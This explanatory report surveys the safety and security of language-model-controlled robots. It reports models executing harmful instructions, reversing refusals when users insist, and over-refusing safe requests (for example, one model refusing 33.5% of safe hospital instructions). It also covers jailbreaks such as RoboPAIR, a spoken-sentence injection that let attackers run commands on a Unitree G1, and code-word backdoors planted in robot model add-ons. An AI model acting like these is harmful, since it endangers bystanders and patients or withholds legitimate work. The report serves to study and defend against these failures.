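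Many of the attempts failed. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that in the first round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. However, the robots' clumsiness is poor protection against harm because developers are working to remove it.

### A study that disagrees

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which the instruction sounds innocent but the scene makes it dangerous. In one, the user asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The study presented each task in six ways, from a chat question to control of a simulated arm, and always included the information that revealed the hazard.

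On average, the models took the harmful action in 14% of cases in the chat and 47% on the simulated arm, but the whole increase came from the three models with published weights.

The table also shows what the models did in versions of the tasks that had a safe solution, such as a clear space on the worktop for the knife. These figures cover all the tests in which the model controlled the robot step by step.

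| Model | Harmful action: chat / simulated arm | With a safe solution: harmful action / safe solution / declined or asked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% / 80% | 38% / 31% / 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% / 80% | 42% / 34% / 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% / 90% | 66% / 23% / 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | At most 10% in both | 0% / 16% / 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 10% in both | 0% / 16% / 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Between 11% and 31% in both | 3% / 53% / 44% |

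GPT-6 Astra did very well in Alt's tests, but it refused only 2 of 100 tasks in the first round of the real-arm tests by Sun and colleagues. The design of the controls may explain the difference. In Alt's tests, the model chose from named skills such as picking up or pouring, could look up what a laboratory container held, and had a command for speaking to the user. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, it had to work out each gripper position from camera pictures. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matter. But the two results show that a model's refusal rate on one robot may not hold on another.

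The two studies also differ on why models fail. Sun and colleagues found that models most often failed by misidentifying the object. In 73% of the harmful cases in Alt's tests, the models had flagged the hazard before acting. The difference is probably partly because many of Alt's scenes included a label or record naming the dangerous substance, so the models didn't have to recognise it by sight.

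Some models refused at first but complied when the user insisted. While controlling the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 cases and complied in another 54 after first refusing. The two GPT models never reversed a refusal. The user's replies contained no new information about the hazard, so the models had no good reason to comply. Alt suggests that users should have to acknowledge the specific danger before overriding a refusal, and that developers need rules for who may override one.

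### Orders to a hospital robot

The tests on robot arms involved no navigation. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) came closer to testing navigation by simulating a mobile robot in a patient's room. They gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or standing in a nurse's way. The models planned which of the robot's 11 skills to use, including moving to a named place, but no robot carried out the plans.

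On average, the models' responses violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models. Newer models did better in both groups, and larger models did better among the open-weight ones. In contrast, Lyu and colleagues suggested that more capable models may be more dangerous because they follow instructions better, though model size made little difference in their own tests with plain requests.

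Instructions to delay an emergency response or change a medical device's settings were harder for most models to refuse than instructions to steal supplies or damage the hospital. One harmful instruction was to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. A doctor might have good reason to ask for this, but a visitor should not ask for it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the robot needs information about who is speaking and what that person is allowed to order, which better refusal training alone can't provide.

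### Refusing too much

A high refusal rate is useful only if the robot still accepts safe requests. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured how often their agents refused safe requests.

Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a similar safe one. The models wrongly refused 11.9% of these safe instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10%. Across all the models, those that refused more harmful instructions did not generally refuse more safe ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more safe instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. Models would probably refuse fewer ordinary errands, because these look less like harmful instructions.

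When controlling the robot in Alt's tests on harmless tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 28%, compared with 9–12% for the other four models. These figures include tasks where the model stopped to ask the user a question and some where the simulated arm failed, so they overstate refusals. Stopping to ask where to pour away a liquid may be sensible in a laboratory, but a robot that asks too often saves its users little work. In a hospital, wrongly refusing to fetch a drug could itself harm a patient.

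### Making refusals more reliable

Adding a general reminder to behave responsibly does little to reduce violations. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 models with the most violations, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one medical model refuse 96.3% of safe instructions, up from 7.0%.

Grover's question before the first movement is more promising, because the model has to decide whether to act before it works out how. It needs only one extra call to the model. But Grover tested it on just three tasks, all with well-known dangers that were fairly obvious from the instruction. A navigation agent may not encounter the danger until later, for example when it turns a corner and there is a child on the floor, so the model would have to answer the question again along the way.

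Training can also teach a robot to refuse dangerous tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) compared two versions of a model on a real robot, using pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that required similar movements. The version trained only on safe tasks completed 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding refusals to the training cut this to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4% compared with 46.0%. The test covered only five kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether the robot would refuse unfamiliar dangerous tasks.

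Developers could train navigation agents in the same way, using pairs of routes that differ only in whether someone would be harmed. But an agent that can refuse only by choosing STOP may decline to enter a bedroom and then stay in the doorway with its camera pointing inside.

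## Security failures found in robots already on sale

A robot that refuses every harmful order can still be dangerous if an intruder takes over the software that drives its motors. Security researchers have found flaws that allow this in hospital delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids, and strangers have hijacked vacuum cleaners in people's homes. Nearly all of these cases involved ordinary software flaws, such as a server that didn't check who owned a robot. None of the reported incidents involved a criminal using a trigger against a navigation agent.

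### Hijacked vacuum cleaners

In the clearest malicious case, in May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, heard odd noises from his Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum and saw in its app that a stranger was using the remote control and live camera. He changed his password and restarted the machine, but a voice then started shouting racist abuse through its speaker. Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets*, which relays an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that another hijacked X2 chased a dog around a Los Angeles home. A third shouted slurs at its owner in El Paso. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports at least three hijackings within a week, but the total is unknown.

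Ecovacs said it had found no evidence that anyone had broken into owners' accounts or its own systems. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports a different explanation, that the intruder had tried passwords stolen from other services. That would mean someone did get into an account. Researchers had also shown how to bypass the camera's PIN. Ecovacs issued a patch, which ABC's sources considered inadequate, and promised X2 owners a further security upgrade that November.

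The DJI Romo case in early 2026 exposed far more robots, but Sammy Azdoufal, the software engineer who found the flaw, only wanted to steer his own vacuum with a games controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He had used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with the servers, so finding the flaw took less expertise than it once would have.

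DJI and Azdoufal differ on who found the flaw first. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that an internal review identified it in late January and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. DJI says its updates fixed the flaw without owners having to do anything, and that it found no evidence that their data was misused. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that the company paid $30,000 for one discovery and had fixed a separate PIN flaw by late February. Azdoufal also found other weaknesses, and TechSpot reports that The Verge judged one of them too severe to publish.

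DJI's statement also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds. If the robot already held them in January, they didn't prevent a flaw that gave one customer access to thousands of homes.

### Hospital delivery robots

SC Media reports that hundreds of hospitals use Aethon's TUG robots to carry medicines and supplies. In 2022, Asher Brass and Daniel Brodie of the security company Cynerio reported five flaws in the server that controls the robots. Cynerio began investigating when a researcher working at a customer's hospital noticed unusual network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors.

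*Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says an attacker without a password could have taken full control of the robots' functions, stopped the service or obtained sensitive information. The advisory rates the most serious flaw 9.8 out of 10. Brass says in Industrial Cyber's *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots* that an intruder could also have watched the robots' cameras live.

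Aethon updated the software and checked the firewalls at every site. CISA knew of no public exploit aimed at the flaws, and there is no sign that anyone used them to attack a hospital. Because the flaws were in the server, an attacker could have sent a robot to the wrong place without misleading its sensors.

### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree's robots are the most similar of these machines to those attacked in laboratories, because they walk among people and the newer models take spoken commands. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The flaw let anyone within range take complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid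 that the magazine knew of.

One infected robot could also search for others nearby and infect them without human help. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that spread in practice would depend on how owners had set up and updated their robots. There is no count of the exposed robots. One of them was a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing, and Makris says the force ignored his attempts to warn it.

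Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May. They went public after the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

Three researchers from the security company DARKNAVY then found another weakness in the G1. Its radio remote control had no encryption and only very weak checks on who was using it, according to heise online's *39C3*, a report on their talk at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers steered a G1 without its pairing password and without ever having touched it. Unitree told them that only its next generation of hardware could remove this weakness, which leaves existing owners without a complete fix.

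The researchers put G1 sales at over 50,000, which looks too high compared with Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 19,100 from all manufacturers in the first half of 2026.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme described two more ways to take full control of the EDU version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. The flaws gave him control of the computer that runs the camera, speakers and motors. He also made one robot attack another automatically, but tested this only with two robots in the same room.

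Unitree responded better this time. In July it closed a flaw in its cloud service that had let people obtain the security key for a robot they didn't own. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* reports that the company paid Laflamme $5,000 and had released its first updates. Хакер more cautiously reports that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said which public versions contained them, so owners couldn't tell whether their robots were protected.

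Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December news round-up, also reports flaws in Shark vacuum cleaners and a military-style robot dog. It cites a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which could be exploited without touching the machine. On its own, the round-up is weak evidence for these claims, but they fit the pattern of the better-documented cases.

### A sentence that gave away the whole robot

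Only one of these takeovers worked by misleading a language model. In the DARKNAVY talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe how a single spoken or typed sentence made the G1's AI agent run commands on the robot's computer. They say that by also exploiting a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, an attacker could gain complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker.

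The attack resembles the inserted text that misled simulated robots, but PINA's text made a navigation agent choose a worse route, while the DARKNAVY sentence let the attackers get into the underlying software through the language model. After that, they no longer needed the model. This worked because the model's answers could become system commands. A navigation model that can only choose a waypoint or STOP would not have given them the same access, however badly they misled it.

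One of the flaws Laflamme found was also in the software for the G1's AI chat. It was an ordinary error in how that software handles files, so a better-trained language model would not have prevented it.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Qu, of the DARKNAVY team, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist. The team needed an hour to gain control of a robot dog from another company, Deep Robotics. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that hijacked robots spread attacks to other robots at GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai.

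Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that these robots are so easy to take over partly because Unitree often left remote login and low-level motor control switched on for developers. About 80% of the company's robot dogs went to researchers, schools and consumers in 2024. Car makers normally turn off remote login and similar functions before a car goes on sale. Unitree set up a security department only in the second half of 2025, and Deep Robotics still had none that December.

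### The harm so far

The confirmed harms from malicious intruders are racist abuse, a frightened dog and strangers watching through cameras in people's homes. The Romo flaw also compromised privacy, even though Azdoufal did not exploit it. None of the reports describes an injury caused by an intruder.

Robots have hurt people without an attacker being involved. Xu, of the DARKNAVY team, told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a robot dog had run into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records a G1 that kicked an engineer while imitating human movements. These accidents show that the machines are strong enough to injure someone. Several research teams have taken control of the G1, so an attacker could probably use one to hurt somebody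 deliberately.

Privacy intrusions are probably the most underreported. Swenson discovered his intruder because he heard noises and then shouting from his vacuum. He might never have noticed someone who only watched through the camera.

### Has anyone used a trigger outside research?

The closest case on a commercial robot is another DARKNAVY demonstration, in which the team altered the G1's control software so that the robot threw hard punches at a test dummy when it heard a code word. The researchers staged the demonstration themselves, and the trigger was in the ordinary program code that controls movement, not in a model's training.

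DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports an October 2026 laboratory test in which computer scientists gave a robot's language model a backdoor that responds to a secret code word. According to РБК-Україна's *ШІ-роботів можна запрограмувати на небезпечні дії*, the researchers were from Binghamton University and trained a malicious add-on for an existing language model on 5,000 household tasks in a virtual home. One of the planted plans was to put the family cat on the stove and turn the stove on. They also tested a real robot arm on a Segway base, which was supposed to fetch an apple and slice it. The robot behaved normally until it heard the code word.

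Hiding the backdoor in an add-on makes this attack more realistic than those in many backdoor studies. Robot companies often adapt a general language model with add-ons from other developers, such as one for kitchen work, so a dishonest developer could supply the backdoor without breaking into anything. Removing the backdoor usually also stopped the add-on from doing its ordinary job. But the researchers tested only open models, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a company's closed system.

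There appears to be no public record of a triggered attack on a language-guided robot outside research. This is somewhat reassuring, because a wave of dramatic attacks would have been hard to hide, but it is only weak evidence that occasional attacks have not happened.

The first is that attackers have had few opportunities, because vacuum cleaners and TUG robots don't follow written routes, and robots that do are mostly in trials and demonstrations. The second is that a successful attack might look like a fault. DJI could examine its server activity and conclude that most of it came from researchers, but a painting that makes a robot stop leaves no such record.

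An example with invented numbers shows how little silence can mean. Suppose ten triggered attacks had taken place, and each had a 10% chance that somebody would recognise it and report it publicly. The chance of no reports at all would be

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Even if all ten attacks had happened, there would be about a one in three chance of hearing about none of them. If the attacks were as obvious as a vacuum cleaner shouting abuse, and each had a 90% chance of being reported, hearing about none would be almost impossible.

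### How an intrusion could help an attack on the model

Flaws in robots already on sale show that intruders can sometimes get the access that laboratory attacks are often criticized for assuming, though each attack would still need more than that access.

| Laboratory attack | Access it assumes | Real flaw that could help | What the attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that stops the robot at an object | Control of the model's training | Ecovacs base stations accepted unchecked updates | A tampered model that runs on the target robot |
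| Haze on the camera pictures | The camera stream, action probabilities and route scores | Full control of the G1's main computer | A navigation model on that robot, and a way to score its routes |
| False facts in the planner's list | A way to change entries | Full control of the G1's main computer | A planner that relies on such a list |
| Recoloured furniture | The model's weights and a 3D scan of the building | Camera images and floor plans from Romo vacuums | The weights and a much more accurate scan |
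| Backdoor through shared training | Several of the homes that take part | One account's access to nearly 7,000 Romo vacuums | A fleet that trains together, and a way to alter its updates |

The flaw in the first row shows how an intruder might replace a robot's software. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* says that the base stations did not check whether updates were genuine. Ecovacs had released fixes for all the affected models by July 2025, and CISA knew of no attacks. A vacuum's base station has no navigation agent, but the same flaw in a language-guided robot could let an intruder install a model with a backdoor without having to persuade the owner to download it.

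A single server flaw like DJI's (last row) could expose a whole fleet at once, which is relevant to the doubt about whether an attacker could control enough homes to poison shared training. But the reports on the Romo describe remote control and access to data, and don't show that Azdoufal could have changed the vacuums' software.

White-box access may be the easiest kind to get. An attacker can buy one robot, take full control of it and copy any model stored on it, then design an attack that should work on every robot with the same model. This fails if the model runs elsewhere. According to heise online, the G1 uses ChatGPT to interpret spoken commands, so the model's weights are presumably not stored on the robot.

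For a single act of theft or spying, however, someone who already controls the robot's motors can drive it into the bedroom and does not need a painting to send it there. This is probably one reason why the real intruders used only the remote control.

A backdoor is more useful to an intruder who expects to lose access. Someone who comes within Bluetooth range of a robot once could leave a tampered model behind, and the robot would respond to the trigger months later, without a network connection and after the maker had fixed the original flaw. Ordinary malicious code can also persist. Makris warns that an intruder could hide a program in a Unitree robot's startup routine and block new firmware. A security specialist can find such a program by reading the code, but would see only numbers in a model's weights. The backdoor would also survive an update that replaced the software but not the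 model.

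## Safeguards that do not rely on the navigation model

A backdoored model can stay on a robot after the maker has fixed every other flaw, so operators need safeguards that work even when the navigation model is wrong. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a good test case, a hospital robot that has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. If an attacker has tampered with or misled its navigation model, the robot might enter an isolation room, deliver to the wrong station, drive into a patient or stop in a corridor.

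Safeguards separate from the navigation model can block most of these wrong movements or reduce their harm. A triggered stop is the hardest behaviour to deal with because it looks like safe conduct, so safeguards that only restrict movement do not prevent it.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

A plan checker tests a robot's planned actions before the robot carries them out. The best-documented one is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works in three steps:

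1. The designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language and lists the actions the robot can take. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. A second language model receives these rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. It turns the general rules into specific ones for that building. This model never receives the user's instruction, so the user can't talk it into writing weaker rules.
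3. An ordinary program compares the plan with the specific rules. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that obeys them all.

The specific rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or never. For the hospital robot, one rule might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{isolation room})$$

**G** means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to the isolation room. The program in the third step always determines correctly whether a plan breaks this rule, but it can't detect whether the language model wrote the wrong rule or left one out. The researchers attribute RoboGuard's failures to such mistakes. For example, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

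RoboGuard's rules change as the robot's map changes. In one demonstration, the user told a robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while its map showed nobody, then blocked it from approaching the person it found.

### Tests of RoboGuard, and attacks on it

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and entering a dangerous area. They worded each in ten ways and tried all 70 requests in three types of simulated environment, for 210 tests per attack. The strongest attack used RoboPAIR, a program that keeps rewording a harmful request to get the planner to accept it.

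| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as fiction | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the specific rules | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

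The last four rows show attacks on the checker itself. Knowing the rules helped the attacker look for gaps in them, but about 95% of attempts still failed. In the office-building tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The unguarded planner, which ran on GPT-4o, refused nearly all the plain requests. *BadNAVer* used different requests, however, and MapGPT, running on the same model, accepted most of them.

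RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten safe tasks. The tasks were simple, such as finding somewhere to sit or checking whether a door was closed, so they don't show what would happen if a nurse had a good reason to send the robot into an isolation room.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR got all 35 harmful requests past the unguarded planner and none past RoboGuard. With 35 trials, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence.

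### Less favourable results from 2026

RoboGuard did worse in later tests by other researchers. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six safeguards on 300 dangerous and 300 safe household instructions. The researchers used five methods to get the dangerous instructions past the planner and counted how often the harm happened in the simulator.

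| Safeguard | Harm happened | Never intervened in a dangerous run | Average time added per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | – |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 35.6% | 80.5% | Almost none |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 82.1% | 7.6 seconds |
| Llama Guard (checks the instruction's text) | 20.1% | 40.0% | Under 1 second |
| MADRA (several models debate) | 13.4% | 22.1% | 9.7 seconds |
| RoboSafe (checks every action) | 5.8% | 7.2% | 22.8 seconds |

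RoboGuard appears to have halved the harm, but its interventions can't explain the whole drop. It intervened in only 17.9% of dangerous runs. Even if every one of those runs would otherwise have ended in harm, the rate would have fallen only to

$$47.7\% - 17.9\% = 29.8\%$$

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again, but making it plan again would itself be an intervention. Some of the drop must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs.

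The tasks probably explain much of the difference from RoboGuard's original results. Many of the household instructions involved fire, electric shock or poisoning, which three general rules may not cover well. The original tests mainly involved going to places and inspecting things, so they are more relevant to a delivery robot.

RoboSafe had a low harm rate, but it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a safeguard. Llama Guard blocked only 2.7% of the safe instructions. Giving Llama Guard the camera image as well as the text made it miss more dangerous runs, possibly because most of the image showed harmless household objects.

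*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result, using a checker called RuleGraph. RuleGraph judges each part of an instruction, drops the harmful parts, and tests plans against each rule separately before combining them. On RoboGuard's 70 requests, no attack succeeded against RuleGraph, even when the attacker could see its internal decisions. RoboGuard let through 5.7% of attacks, or 10% when the attacker could see its internal workings.

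Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard and traced every harmful plan that got past it to a wrong rule. In one case, the instruction was to leave an oven on with its door open, but RoboGuard's model wrote a rule against turning the oven *off*.

RuleGraph also blocked every attack in 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed safe and harmful requests. It handled 83.5% of these instructions correctly, compared with 16.5% for RoboGuard, and completed all 40 instructions in a separate safe set. However, the developers wrote the 97 instructions themselves and tested plans against written descriptions of buildings, without a robot. With 70 trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence.

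### The gap between a plan and a movement

More fundamentally, these checkers can't detect a wrong turn if they receive only the robot's plan. The hospital robot's plan might be "go to Nurse Station 101", which breaks no rule. A backdoor or a recoloured sofa takes effect later, when the navigation model chooses the individual movements. HAMT doesn't produce a plan, so the checkers would have nothing to check.

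A forbidden zone is a map rule meant to keep a robot out of an area such as a bedroom or an isolation room. Software separate from the navigation model rejects any path into the zone, whether the path results from a backdoor, a misleading sign or a harmful order. This safeguard fails if an intruder can edit the map or if the robot is wrong about its own position.

In Chepuri and Srivastava's scenario, a printed notice redirects a robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 103. A fixed zone won't prevent this, because the station is a safe place for the robot to go. Their system, AuthGuard-R, compares each action with a mission that an authorised person has digitally signed. The mission specifies the robot, the package, the permitted areas and the time limit. AuthGuard-R also labels each piece of information with its source and doesn't let text from the camera change the destination.

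AuthGuard-R compares details of an action with the signed mission. This protects better than a reminder in the model's prompt, which did little against inserted text. In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed the attacker's change 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is unsurprising, since the attacks changed the kinds of details that the system checks. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the system in a robot simulator.

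The stricter check also means that the robot has to ask an authorised person for a new mission if Station 101 really is closed. That is reasonable in a staffed hospital, but a patrol robot might wait all night for an answer.

### Limits on speed and force

A patient in a permitted corridor needs a different kind of protection. A limit on speed reduces the harm from a collision whatever the model chooses, because the energy of a moving robot grows with the square of its speed. It also shortens the distance the robot needs to stop:

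$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the braking deceleration. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.4 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs only 0.23 metres and has one ninth of the kinetic energy. A force limit similarly reduces the harm a robot can do when it pushes against a door or a person.

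Other filters change or reject a dangerous movement instead of capping its speed. Taheri and colleagues describe one for robot arms that corrects a command only when a collision is imminent, and another for navigation that overrides the planned motion but stays as close to the original path as it safely can. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes filters that reject any plan that would take the robot outside a precomputed set of safe states.

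These filters have to be fast. Li and colleagues warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct safety decision is useless if it comes too late. RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds to an average task, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would cover 7.6 metres in that time. It therefore suits approving a plan in advance, but not reacting when a patient steps out of a doorway.

The limits should also run on separate hardware, such as the motor controller, where they would be harder to remove. The intruders who took full control of a Unitree G1's main computer could presumably have switched off any speed limit that existed only in that computer's software.

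An emergency stop is the last protection against dangerous movement. It should cut power to the motors without going through the navigation model. It works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, and it does not help once the robot has stopped.

### Noticing a stop that looks safe

If a painting triggers the hospital robot's backdoor and makes it choose STOP, the zone restriction, speed limit and collision filter will not intervene, because the robot is stationary in a permitted corridor and touching nobody.

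A plan checker could require the robot to move on. RoboGuard's standard instructions to its language model include a rule for places the robot might obstruct, which for an exit would be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{goto}(\text{exit}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{exit})\big)$$

**F** means "eventually", so a robot that goes to the exit must later do something else. But the rule sets no deadline, and it applies to the robot's plan, not to what the robot does when a trigger interrupts that plan. AuthGuard-R can't solve the problem either, because rejecting an action doesn't make a stationary robot move. Chepuri and Srivastava count keeping a robot stopped with false warnings as an attack on its mission.

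The operator therefore needs a mission monitor, a separate program that knows where the robot should be and by when. It should check three things:

- **Progress:** whether the robot has stood still for too long.
- **Arrival:** whether the robot is really at Station 101 when it reports that it has finished. The monitor needs its own evidence of this, such as a nurse scanning the package, because a false STOP looks the same.
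- **Time:** whether the delivery is late, which also catches long detours.

For a patrol robot, the monitor should record when the robot passed each checkpoint, not just that it finished the round.

Waiting longer before sounding an alarm reduces false alarms but delays help. Suppose a hospital has 200 deliveries a day, and crowded lifts and corridors hold up 10% of trips for more than one minute but only 1% for more than three. Without any attack, an alarm after one minute would go off 20 times a day, compared with twice for an alarm after three minutes. The extra two minutes are probably acceptable for most medicines but not for the most urgent ones.

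An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. Conventional navigation software can move the robot along a stored route until it is past the trigger. This is a better fallback than restarting the model, which is unlikely to help while the painting is still in view. If the stored route fails, a staff member can collect the medicine, or a second robot with a different model can take over. For a patrol, a guard or a fixed camera could cover the part of the site the robot missed.

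The case for mission monitoring is based on reasoning rather than experiments, because neither RoboGuard's tests nor the comparison by Wang and colleagues included an attack that only made the robot stop. Researchers could plant a STOP backdoor and measure how long the monitor took to detect the stop, how often the fallback completed the delivery, and how many false alarms staff had to handle.

| Abnormal behaviour | Plan checker | Forbidden zone | Speed and force limits | Emergency stop | Mission monitor and fallback |
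|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful order | Often blocks it | Only if it involves a forbidden place | Reduce injury | If someone reacts in time | Unlikely to help |
| Enters the isolation room | Only if the room is in the plan | Blocks it | No help | If someone reacts in time | May notice afterwards |
| Goes to the wrong nurse station | Only with a signed mission | No help | No help | If someone notices | Detects it |
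| Drives into a patient | Only if this is in the plan | No help | Reduce injury | If someone reacts in time | No help |
| Stops in the corridor | No help | No help | No help | No help | Detects it and gets the delivery moving |

The safeguards also need to fail independently. If two safeguards each miss 5% of wrong movements, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of wrong movements will get past both. But if both rely on the same map, one false entry in it can make both fail. A survey by Liu and colleagues found that most defences concentrate on actions and on monitoring during operation, and that the integrity of the robot's picture of its surroundings has been studied much less.

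A safeguard that uses another AI model to predict what will happen can also be wrong. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model, if compromised, can approve a dangerous action with high confidence. Simple limits on position and speed are less flexible but much easier to test.

### Checking a downloaded model

Before installing a model, an operator can check its digital signature, which shows who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. The check would prevent the kind of tampering that Ecovacs's base stations allowed when they accepted unchecked updates, but it wouldn't catch the attacker in the yoga-ball study, who publishes the model under their own name and can give it a valid signature.

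The operator needs to know how the developer made the model. Li and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune robot models on demonstrations from many sources, some of them unvetted. A useful record would list the training data, the image encoder and any add-ons, so that an operator who hears about a compromised component can tell whether a robot contains it.

Ordinary tests and backdoor detectors can both miss a trigger, but it can do harm only where the robot encounters it. A hospital could therefore drive a new robot past every door, painting and large object on its routes, from several directions, and look for places where it repeatedly stops or turns away. Suppose a trigger works only half the time. The chance that it fails on five independent passes is

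$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

This test would catch most triggers already in the building, including the door and the painting that He and colleagues used, but it can't catch an object that an attacker brings in later. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after each model update.

### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation, one of two EU laws that deal with tampering, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists two of the regulation's requirements as relevant: 1.1.9, on protecting the machine's software and data against corruption, and 1.2.1(f), on the safety and reliability of control systems. According to ABB's *What machine builders need to know about the EU Machinery Regulation*, the regulation covers only the cybersecurity risks that affect a machine's safety.

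In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the European Commission in January to postpone these two requirements to 11 December 2027, because the technical standards were not due until late 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August summary of the rules, still gives January 2027 as the regulation's start date and mentions no exception, so manufacturers would be safer planning for that date.

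The Cyber Resilience Act is broader and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Controls, Drives & Automation's *prepare for Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that the Act covers products that connect to another device or a network, and requires manufacturers to consider cybersecurity from planning through to maintenance. The Act is therefore more relevant to flaws such as the one that exposed thousands of Romo vacuums. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026.

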